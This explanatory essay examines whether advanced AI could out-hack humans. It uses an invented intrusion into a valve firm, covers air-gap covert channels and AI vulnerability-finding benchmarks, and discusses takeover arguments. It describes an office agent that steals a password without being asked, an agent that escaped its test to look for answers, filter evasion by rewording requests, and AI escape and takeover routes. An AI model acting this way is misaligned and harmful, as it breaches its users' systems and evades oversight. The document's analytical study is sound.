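# Advanced AI as a cyberattacker: new attack routes, social engineering and repurposed hardware

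## What an attacker does and what is claimed about AI

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into computer systems without permission, usually to steal information, extort money or stop the systems working. Self-spreading attack programs have existed for decades, but they do only what their authors wrote into them. When an intruder met an unfamiliar network, a person had to work out what to do next. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (April 2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that hacking had until then been an exclusively human activity, and predicted that AI would come to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster and more widely than people can. His prediction covered social, economic and political systems as well as computers, but the narrower claim about computers is easier to test.

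### An invented intrusion

Tarn Valves is a fictional company of forty people that makes control valves for waterworks. A rival has paid an attacker to get the drawings of Tarn's next valve. The attacker lives in another country and knows only the company's name.

The attacker starts by reading public information about Tarn, a stage that security people call reconnaissance. Tarn's website names its staff. A job advertisement mentions the brand of gateway that employees use to log in from home, and a trade fair programme shows that Tarn had a stand there. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), an influential paper from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, gives conference proceedings and mailing lists as typical sources.

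The gateway can be reached from the internet, so a vulnerability in it would let the attacker straight in. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Tarn has installed every patch the gateway's maker has issued, so the attacker would need a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. The attacker doesn't have one, and the staff look like easier targets.

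The attacker registers a web address one letter away from the trade fair's, rents a server, and writes to Tarn's bookkeeper about an unpaid invoice for the stand. This is spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one person or organisation. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or approval. The attached document carries an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case an old one in the bookkeeper's document reader. The reader's maker released a fix last spring, but nobody at Tarn installed it. When the bookkeeper opens the invoice, the exploit installs a small remote-control program that restarts whenever the laptop does and contacts the rented server for instructions. The attacker now has a foothold, the first access inside the network.

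That isn't much use yet, because the bookkeeper's account can open invoices but not drawings. In a forgotten setup file on the laptop, the attacker finds the password of the outside contractor who maintains Tarn's computers. The contractor is an administrator, so using this password is privilege escalation, which means moving from a weak account to a stronger one. The attacker logs in to the file server with it, and from there to the chief engineer's workstation. Going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. None of these steps requires another software flaw, and the server's log shows only that the contractor logged in.

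The drawings are on the workstation. The attacker compresses them and sends them out over three nights, in pieces small enough to pass for the nightly backup. Getting data out like this is called exfiltration. The whole sequence, from the job advertisement to the last upload, is the attack path. The attacker can't reach the calibration data for the new valve, which are stored on a computer in the test hall that Tarn has never connected to any network. This separation is called an air gap.

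Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (packaging the exploit and the remote-control program into something deliverable), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives", such as the theft. They call the sequence a kill chain, a military term, because the attacker has to get through every stage and one working defence stops the attack. Tarn would have kept its drawings if the bookkeeper had phoned the trade fair or a firewall had blocked the laptop's calls to an unknown server.

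They also point out that a zero-day is wasted if the attacker reuses tools or servers that defenders recognise from earlier attempts. So being excellent at finding vulnerabilities doesn't by itself make an AI a successful intruder. But Hutchins and colleagues expect reuse because an intrusion has to be economical. That was a fair assumption about human attackers in 2011, and it gets weaker if a machine can write new tools with little effort.

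ATT&CK, kept by the US non-profit MITRE, is a more detailed catalogue. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. MITRE sorts the techniques under fourteen tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims. The Tarn intrusion involves thirteen of them, including the less obvious "resource development" (the false web address and the rented server), "persistence" (the program that restarts with the laptop) and "defense evasion" (the uploads that look like a backup). It lacks only "impact", which the security company CyberArk describes as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. A ransomware gang would have added this by locking the victim's files and demanding payment.

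### Chatbots, agents and filters

A chatbot can draft the invoice email for an attacker, but the attacker still has to send it, read the reply, and decide what to do on the laptop. An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person choosing each one.

Much of the difference lies in the software around the model, known as scaffolding. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, an analysis of AI's likely effect on cybersecurity, defines scaffolding as the system that supplies the model with instructions and data and carries out the actions it specifies, such as sending an email or opening a web page. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it on a real computer and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. At Tarn, an agent might list the machines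 on the network, pick the one with "engineering" in its name, fail to log in, and look for a better password. As a practical consequence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, people have fewer chances to step in before an agent that goes wrong does harm.

Golden Gate Institute distinguishes two kinds of skill that go into an intrusion. Building an exploit is a narrow technical skill with a clear goal, since the exploit either works or doesn't. Researching the bookkeeper and keeping up a false conversation takes what the institute calls broad agentic skill, where the task is open-ended and success is harder to define. A machine can check its own exploit by running it, but before sending an email it has no comparable way to check whether the bookkeeper will believe it. Good results on one kind of skill therefore don't automatically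 carry over to the other.

Companies that sell access to AI models use several safeguards against customers turning the models into hacking agents. They train the models to refuse dangerous hacking requests and add cyber classifiers, which are filters that block such requests or the resulting outputs in a deployed product. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's classifiers, which block work such as ransomware development or mass data theft when a user requests it. Companies also monitor accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets its model to refuse a wider range of hacking help for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk.

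To measure how well a model can hack, researchers often switch off its classifiers, the filters meant to block misuse. They usually run the tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out and measuring attacks. The agent works alone on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disables developers' classifiers in such tests to measure the most a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). With the filters on, a failed run could mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that a filter stopped it. Only the first would be reassuring, because some users get round filters by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot keep a filter in place at all.

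A score from such a test therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could get the product to do. The model may also be able to do more than the score shows, because results depend heavily on the prompt and the particular test, and better scaffolding may later improve them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.

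### The claim

One very strong form of the claim appears on the page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page says that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. This is nearly true by definition if it refers only to access, since the AI can send the same commands over the same network. The claim that an AI would also have the necessary skill needs evidence, and "anything" is too broad to test.

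A testable version of the claim is that a sufficiently capable AI agent could do three things at least as well as a skilled human hacker: find and use ways into a system that the defenders had not foreseen; deceive or pressure people into giving access, information or approval; and repurpose hardware for functions that its designers did not intend and defenders do not expect.

"Not foreseen" needs a standard, because otherwise the claim is too easy to satisfy. Tarn's owner never thought about the contractor's password, but professional intruders routinely look for saved passwords, so an agent that found it would have surprised only Tarn. A more impressive agent would find a zero-day in the gateway and skip the email, or combine several weaknesses, each too minor for anyone to worry about, into an attack path that no one had mapped. It might also start by tampering with the maintenance software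 that the contractor installs for every customer. That would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services that the target trusts.

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities define a demanding form of this ability as the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human involvement, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A hardened target is a system built and configured to resist attack, with known weaknesses removed. Tarn is not hardened, since it has a year-old document reader and a password stored in a file, so an agent well short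 of OpenAI's threshold could steal from it.

The deception starts with the invoice and can continue after it. If the bookkeeper writes back to ask which trade fair this was, the attacker has to send a plausible answer soon. The attacker could also call the contractor's help desk, pretend to be the chief engineer locked out an hour before a deadline, and get a password without exploiting any software flaw that could be patched.

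Hardware could help the attacker in two places at Tarn. The office printer is a small computer with a network connection, and few firms check their printers for intruders. An attacker who ran the remote-control program there would still be inside after Tarn had wiped the bookkeeper's laptop. The other place is the test hall. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown that a computer with no network connection can still send data out. Schneier's *Jumping Air Gaps* lists some of their methods: varying the noise of the cooling fan, changing the air temperature in patterns, and blinking the hard drive's light at a camera on a drone outside the window. *GSMem*, a paper from the university, describes software that uses the computer's memory to emit radio signals at mobile-phone frequencies.

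Each of these is a covert channel, a means of sending information through something not built for communication. A side channel, by contrast, is a physical trace that computation leaves anyway, such as its timing, power use or radio emission, which an eavesdropper can measure to learn something about what the machine is doing. The covert channels would get the calibration data out of the test hall only if the attacker's software were already running on the isolated computer, so somebody would first have to carry the program in, perhaps unknowingly on a USB stick. People invented all of these methods. The claim about AI is that an agent could think of such a use by itself, for whatever equipment it found.

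### Can it, did someone tell it to, would it do it anyway

Even if an AI agent rather than a person took Tarn's drawings, someone may have told it to. The rival's hired attacker may have typed the firm's name and the word "drawings" and left the rest to the agent. Guru and colleagues call a similar arrangement "human intent, AI execution", in which a person sets the direction and the AI handles the tactics. Alternatively, the attacker may have run the intrusion by hand and used AI only to polish the email.

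The same steps can happen without an attacker. Suppose a salesperson at Tarn asks an office agent to send a customer the latest drawings by five o'clock. The agent's account has no access to them, so it searches for another way, finds the contractor's password in the setup file, logs in to the engineer's workstation and sends the drawings. The agent has escalated its privileges, moved laterally and removed data, although nobody asked it to break in.

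These cases show the difference between three questions that people often confuse: whether the AI can carry out an attack, whether a person directs it, and whether the AI would do it unasked. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* distinguishes people using AI systems to hack from AI systems that themselves become hackers. That distinction isn't quite enough, because a system that finds vulnerabilities on its own may still be following somebody's orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies cyberattacks as malicious use and the loss of human control over AI systems as a malfunction. The salesperson's agent belongs with the malfunctions, even though its individual steps would look the same in Tarn's logs as a criminal's.

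An AI can act unasked to different degrees. The salesperson supplied the goal, and the agent supplied only the illegitimate means. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as an agent that plans and carries out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. It warns of accidents caused by badly specified or misread instructions, and the salesperson's case is of this kind. An AI that broke into Tarn for a purpose no person had given it would be much stranger, and evidence that agents cut corners on assigned tasks is at most indirect evidence that an AI would do this.

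Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. A high score on a cyber range shows ability in a setting where the researchers asked for an attack. A criminal's successful use of AI shows that the model had the ability and that a person directed it, but not what the same model would do in the sales office. An agent that tried the contractor's password unasked and got it wrong would have shown the inclination without the skill. The remedies also differ. Banning a criminal's account stops that criminal, at least for a while, but a ban would not address the Tarn case, where the salesperson's account is in good standing.

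## The argument that capable AI would be a capable attacker

People made this argument well before it could be tested on a real AI. The best-known early version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world if it tried. The book lists six tasks that would matter in such an attempt and calls great skill at any of them a "superpower". Two are hacking and social manipulation, and the others are strategy, technology research, economically productive work and improving its own intelligence. Hacking would let the AI take over other people's computers, steal money, hijack infrastructure or military robots, and escape if its makers had confined it. With social manipulation, it could recruit human helpers or persuade its makers to let it out.

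According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI as good as the best human hacker wouldn't meet that standard, but it could still easily rob Tarn Valves.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) does not assume superintelligence. The report, which has 26 authors and followed a workshop in Oxford, covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only people or organisations that mean harm. Its argument starts from ordinary properties of software. An AI system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI also spreads quickly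 and gives its user anonymity and distance from the victim.

From these properties they predict that familiar attacks will reach more victims and come from more attackers, that attacks beyond any human's ability will appear, and that the typical attack will become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Much of this follows if AI weakens the trade-off between sending a crude message to a million people and a careful one to Tarn's bookkeeper. If software does the research and writing, an attacker can send everybody a careful message, even in a language the attacker doesn't speak. They use Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, as an example of something people can't do by hand. Its makers could no longer send it commands once it was on air-gapped computers, but a program able to make its own decisions wouldn't need them.

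Schneier added that AI would find routes people don't think of, because it considers more kinds of solution and doesn't share their unspoken assumptions. In one example from *The Coming AI Hackers*, a programmer rewarded an AI for steering a robot vacuum cleaner without hitting its bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive backwards, because there were no sensors on the back.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in 2022 on the blog Cold Takes, returned to Bostrom's question but assumed AIs only about as capable as people. Karnofsky worried about their number. Suppose that training such an AI takes 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. These are rough figures from a forecast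 in which such AI arrives around 2036, but the conclusion depends only on training taking vastly more computation than running a copy.

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. Attacking a system is a search, and the attacker can check whether it has succeeded.
2. General skill at programming and planning carries over to attacking.
3. AI is free of human limits on attention, headcount and patience.
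4. Real systems, including the people in them, contain routes that nobody has discovered.
5. Someone will direct the AI at targets, or the AI will take such a route to reach a goal of its own.

### Checking for success

Brundage and colleagues list features that make a task promising for AI: an exact simulation of it, quick signals of progress, many examples of people doing it well, or little need for common sense. Writing an exploit has several of these features. For example, an attacker who wants to get through Tarn's gateway can buy the same model of gateway, practice on it at home, and see at once whether each attempt works.

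Tarn's own network is a much worse place to search. A failed login there reveals almost nothing about how close the attempt came, and it may raise an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who can make 300 attempts undisturbed gets in about 95% of the time. Now suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, even with unlimited attempts.

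The attacker can respond by doing as much of the searching as possible away from the victim's systems. Brundage and colleagues note that public services check uploaded files with more than sixty security tools, which could give an AI feedback on evading those tools before it attacks. But the attacker can't practise this way on things specific to Tarn, such as its bookkeeper or the setup file containing the contractor's password.

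In 2021, Schneier thought that this kind of ambiguity would protect human institutions for a while, because an AI needed formal rules and feedback before it could start optimising. He had in mind AI built for one task. Today's agents can read a staff handbook without anyone formalising it first, but they still can't test a lie before telling it. It is therefore much safer to assume that capable AI would be a capable attacker when it uses exploits than when it uses deception.

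### Carrying skill over

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development, which AI agents already do well. An AI developer would also struggle to teach a model either skill without the other, because the mistakes a model finds in order to fix a program are the same ones an attacker looks for.

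But programmers mostly make software work for ordinary use, while attackers look for strange inputs that no ordinary user would enter. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best scores on several tests as of February 2026, and the scores varied widely. Agents scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, but 28.9% on CyberGym, where the agent gets a whole software project and has to produce an input that triggers a vulnerability in it. The best score on CVE-bench, which tests generating attacks, was 12.5%. The researchers attributed the gap to agents being better at writing small pieces of code than at analysing large ones.

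Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, since one test may be harder than another, and scores from February are already old in this field. Still, the scores count against assuming that an AI that is good at programming is equally good at attacking.

Bostrom's general reply to objections of this sort is that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could develop whatever skill it lacks, including empathy and political sense. The common picture of AI as a clever nerd, good with computers and hopeless with people, overlooks this. His reply would settle the matter if such a system existed, but that is a lot to assume in an argument about break-ins at valve companies. A more modest reply works better there. It is enough for the skill to carry over in part, because an agent can use tools that human hackers have already written and can make money even if most of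 its attempts fail.

### Attention, headcount and patience

Human hackers get bored, sleep, worry about prison, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. More importantly, there aren't many good ones. Zhuo and colleagues argue that software security has depended on this shortage for more than a decade. Skilled attackers built careful attacks on a few valuable targets, and everyone else faced generic tools. Tarn was safe from most experts because its drawings weren't worth a month of an expert's time, but they could well be worth an afternoon of an AI agent's time.

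But if one copy of a model overlooks a route, the others may well overlook it too, so a thousand copies aren't much like a thousand different experts. Brundage and colleagues make a related point about robots: those controlled by identical AI systems could all fail at once if they received the same misleading input. Errors also accumulate over a long attack path. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a twenty-step path only about 12% of the time.

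This wouldn't matter to the attacker Zhuo and colleagues have in mind, who wants money from anyone and would get 120 victims from 12% of a thousand companies. That seems right for criminals who will rob whoever they can, but not for a rival who wants Tarn's drawings in particular, or an AI that wants to get out of the one machine it runs on. Each has a single target, and any failed attempt may be the last. Running many copies helps them only if the copies quietly try different things.

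### Undiscovered routes

Modern software is large and complex, and more complexity means more bugs, some of which are vulnerabilities. Schneier puts Windows 10 at about 50 million lines of code and says that applications generally contain hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of them harmless. He also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent, and takes something similar to be true of systems generally, so that all of them will always be exploitable. This is at best an analogy, because Gödel's theorem is about what formal systems that include arithmetic can prove, and it doesn't follow that every short program must have a security hole.

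Even where software has vulnerabilities, defenders may find them first. A software company could run the same AI on its own code before release and fix what turns up, so Schneier expects vulnerability-finding AI to favour defence in the long run. He also expects a dangerous period before that, because there is a lot of old software that nobody can patch.

Brundage and colleagues think it will be much harder to secure humans against manipulation than computers against attack. Schneier recounts an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot deliberately guided 26 people badly through a building. In a simulated emergency shortly afterwards, all 26 still followed it, and no software patch can fix that tendency. Even if Tarn's gateway and document reader had no flaws, the contractor's password would still be in the setup file. One small component could plausibly be free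 of undiscovered attack routes, but it is much less plausible that a whole company could.

### Someone to aim it

The part of this premise about people needs little defense, because criminals already exist. Brundage and colleagues think AI may increase their number, since people are more willing to do harm when they are anonymous and never see the victim. They also worry about future systems that need little expertise to operate and have a "just add your own goals" property.

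AI companies' safeguards don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model. The attacker can remove the model's safety training with a little fine-tuning, as Zhuo and colleagues point out. Safeguards on the strongest closed models can still delay attackers while open models are weaker.

The part of the argument about an AI's own goals is more contentious. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to acquire resources, since resources help with nearly everything. But wanting resources isn't enough to make stealing them a good idea. An agent with a modest task and a deadline might do better to ask for permission, because getting caught stealing would end the task. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that people and states rarely risk everything for a chance of having more, and says only that an AI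 might be different.

But an AI doesn't need grand ambitions to break into a computer system. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in 2026 because it had reasoned that the answers to the test might be on the website of another company, Hugging Face.

The premise is true if either part is, and the human part alone is enough to expect attacks.

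### The comparison with chess

People who make this argument often decline to say how the AI would get in, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the method. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, gives the example of a game against the chess program Stockfish 17. An ordinary player can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As a program gets more intelligent, observers become less sure of what it will do but more sure of the outcome.

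This argument is a good answer to anyone who says that an AI couldn't break in because they can't think of a way, but it doesn't show that the AI would succeed. The prediction about Stockfish is safe because we know what Stockfish is trying to do and its long record shows that it is better than people at chess. To make a similarly safe prediction about hacking, someone would first have to show that the AI is better than people at hacking.

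The sides also start level in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what would happen if they didn't, using Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. The program AlphaZero rates about 3500 and a grandmaster about 2500. A pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so losing the queen should bring AlphaZero down to about 1500. It would then be 1000 points behind the grandmaster and, by the standard Elo formula, would score 1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.3% of the available points. The subtraction is crude, and an engine trained to play without a queen would probably do better, but a large enough handicap can outweigh superhuman skill. An attacker who wants the calibration data from Tarn's test hall, where the computer has no network connection, faces a handicap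 at least as large as a missing queen.

A win also has to be possible. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that someone who had memorised every possible game of chess could be certain of not losing to Stockfish. Nobody could memorise that many games, but it is easy to learn every game of something simple enough. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence, and a small program that its makers have checked completely may be similarly safe from a superintelligent attacker.

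In other ways the comparison understates the defender's problem. AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, or 2%, and is still considered the stronger player. But if an attacker tried a thousand companies and the defense failed 2% of the time, twenty companies would have an intruder. Chess programs are also limited to legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can be sure the program won't knock the pieces over. A hacker who can't get through the gateway can phone the help desk and try to trick someone into giving them access. The defender also has options with no equivalent in chess, though, such as unplugging the server.

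### From breaking in to taking over

Even if all five premises hold and AI can break into a great many systems, that would not by itself give it control of the world. Criminals already break into many systems without gaining such control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning, lists the claim that a superintelligence would have the means to control all the earth's resources as one thesis among several, including claims about what it would want. Those means involve much more than hacking.

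In Bostrom's scenario, the AI makes itself vastly more intelligent before it hacks or manipulates anyone. It then secretly uses both skills to escape confinement and obtain computers, money and helpers. The takeover comes later and typically uses weapons that the AI has invented. Bostrom also mentions hijacking existing weapons or political processes, but thinks this might be unnecessarily slow.

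In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs first need somewhere to run where people can't switch them off. They might recruit allies to rent property and servers, or fake a company's records so that the AIs seem to be doing their normal work. From there they would earn money, recruit more people, and build or seize military equipment. Karnofsky calls this speculative, and says that the worry doesn't depend on any particular route.

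Several of these steps look hard. Access tends not to last, because owners who discover an intruder change passwords, disconnect machines and restore backups. Finding somewhere to run is also harder than breaking in. A commenter on *Memetic Judo 2 Incorporal Switches and Levers Compendium*, a forum post, objects that a large model can't just spread itself over hijacked home computers, because its parts have to exchange too much data to work at a useful speed. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, weakens that objection somewhat by describing a self-spreading program that runs open-weight models on the machines it has captured. But a model that fits on captured machines may be much weaker than one that needs a data centre.

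An AI that has broken into a power company may be able to turn off a city's lights, but that wouldn't make the residents obey it. To control them, the AI would need lasting force, persuasion, or an arrangement in which people depended on it too much to resist.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that greater intelligence must bring matching power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Bostrom thinks one pliable human helper would probably be enough to get the AI through its preparations. That may be true if the helper only has to mix chemicals that the AI has designed, as in one of the book's scenarios. It is less convincing for plans that depend on how millions of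 people will react. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, where most predictions can't be reliable however clever the predictor. An AI could adjust its plan as events unfolded, but only while it still had its access and its helpers.

Finally, if thousands of companies and governments have AIs of similar ability, an attacking AI has to get past theirs. Bostrom says that an agent's power depends on how its abilities compare with those of agents whose goals conflict with its own, and his takeover scenario assumes a superintelligence with no peers. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs won't help if they share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. He says openly that he assumes this coordination from the start. Whether an attack would succeed therefore depends heavily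 on whether the AIs that people use for defence would stay on their side, which a test of hacking skill can't measure.

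## Finding weaknesses nobody knew of

Whether an AI can find ways in that defenders hadn't foreseen depends a lot on how new the way in has to be. Four degrees of novelty are worth separating:

1. A known vulnerability on a new target. The fake invoice sent to Tarn's bookkeeper used an old vulnerability in a document reader that nobody had updated.
2. A new vulnerability of a known kind. Tarn's gateway might copy an overlong username into a space too small for it. Programmers have made that mistake for decades, but nobody has noticed it in this gateway.
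3. A new combination. One vulnerability in the gateway reveals a little of its memory and another changes a little of it. Neither is much use alone, but together they let the attacker in.
4. A new kind of attack. The first people to send data out of an isolated computer by varying the noise of its fan had invented one.

The scale measures originality, not harm. Criminals do plenty of damage with known vulnerabilities.

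### How an agent looks for vulnerabilities

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) is the most detailed public account of an AI model finding unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at hacking. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability.

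The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that one routine never checks the length of its input. It then runs the program with input that should trigger the flaw if the hypothesis is right. If nothing happens, it may add instructions that print what the program is doing, revise its hypothesis and try again. Finally, it reports either that it found no vulnerability or that it found one, with an input that triggers it and steps to reproduce the result.

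Many copies searching the same program would keep finding the same bugs. So the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data arriving from the internet may get a 5. Each copy then took a different file, starting with the highest rated. This only partly answers the worry that a thousand copies of one model aren't like a thousand different experts, because the copies search different files but still think alike. Finally, another copy read each report and threw out real bugs that would hardly ever matter.

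Most of the search was for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. These suit an AI because a standard tool catches the error as it happens, so the agent can't easily mistake a false finding for a real one. Anthropic used this method with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to report 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. Running an exploit is an equally easy way to check that it works.

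Before language models, the main automatic way to find such errors was fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of random input and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary them further, but they don't use the meaning of the code.

Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on and one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. While decoding a frame of video, FFmpeg records which section of the frame each small block belongs to, and it uses one large number to mean "no section yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of sections per frame, so no real section gets that number. But if someone deliberately cuts a frame into tens of thousands of sections, one of them does, and the program then treats an empty place as real data and writes where it shouldn't.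 A fuzzer would have to hit on such a frame by luck, whereas someone reading the code only has to ask what happens if a real section gets that number. The vulnerability is minor, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build an exploit from it.

Fuzzers also struggle with errors that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Mythos Preview found several complete login bypasses, apparently because it could compare what the code did with what a login page is supposed to do. But no tool can confirm these finds automatically, so false alarms are harder to filter out.

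### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, and said that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. The oldest that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. A 17-year-old vulnerability in another operating system, FreeBSD, was much worse, because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. The model found it and wrote a working exploit within several hours, with no human help after the initial request.

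Experts read OpenBSD's code closely, so these finds are good evidence for the premise that real systems contain routes nobody has discovered. A vulnerability's age alone doesn't prove that it was hard to find, since some old code gets little attention. A model also couldn't have recalled these vulnerabilities from its training data, as it might recall known ones, because nobody had reported them.

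The count of thousands is less certain than the individual cases. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic projected from this that it had found over a thousand critical vulnerabilities. However, it sent reviewers the reports that looked most severe, so the rest may be less accurate. Software makers had also fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities by then, so Anthropic couldn't publish the details for outsiders to check.

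Searching was cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old vulnerability. The run that found that vulnerability cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The FreeBSD case is a new vulnerability of a very old kind, in which the program copied incoming data into a space too small for it. The Linux exploits are new combinations of vulnerabilities. Linux puts its core at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. Mythos Preview got round this by using a second vulnerability that let it read memory and find the location. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

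All the Linux exploits, however, required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The agent found vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It also found a vulnerability in the software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart, but couldn't exploit that either.

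Carlini and colleagues say that the techniques were well known and that only the vulnerabilities and the combinations were new. They add that most human hackers don't invent techniques either, which seems right. A model could therefore match a skilled hacker without inventing a new kind of attack.

### A perfect score on old vulnerabilities

Models are hard to compare by the number of zero-days they find, since nobody knows how many there were to find. Benchmarks that use known vulnerabilities solve this problem, but a model may have memorized those vulnerabilities from its training data.

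In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to tests that count a crash as a success, because the difficult part of exploitation comes after the crash. Their benchmark uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The agent gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and has to build an exploit. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code, through reading and writing memory, to running any code it chooses. The vulnerabilities are already known, although the exploits may be new.

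In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code with 21 of the 41. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then can't show how much harder a task they could have managed, or distinguish them from a still better model. Astra's 100% score also doesn't show how it solved the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to build an exploit from the intended vulnerability, then recalled a different known vulnerability and used that to get in. OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score.

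The scoring is generous in another way. Astra had five attempts at each vulnerability, and one complete success earned full marks. A model with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt at every task would get full marks on about 99% of the tasks (1 − 0.4^5). A 60% success rate is good enough for an attacker practising at home, but too low for one who gets a single try at Tarn's gateway.

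OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memorisation probably explains part of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, but these figures don't show how much, because the tests differ in other ways. The newer one requires exploits that work on official releases of Chrome. OpenAI says that 100% may be out of reach on it, because some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow an attacker to run code at all. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score must be some kind of average, presumably over repeated attempts, whereas the old test gave credit for the best of five.

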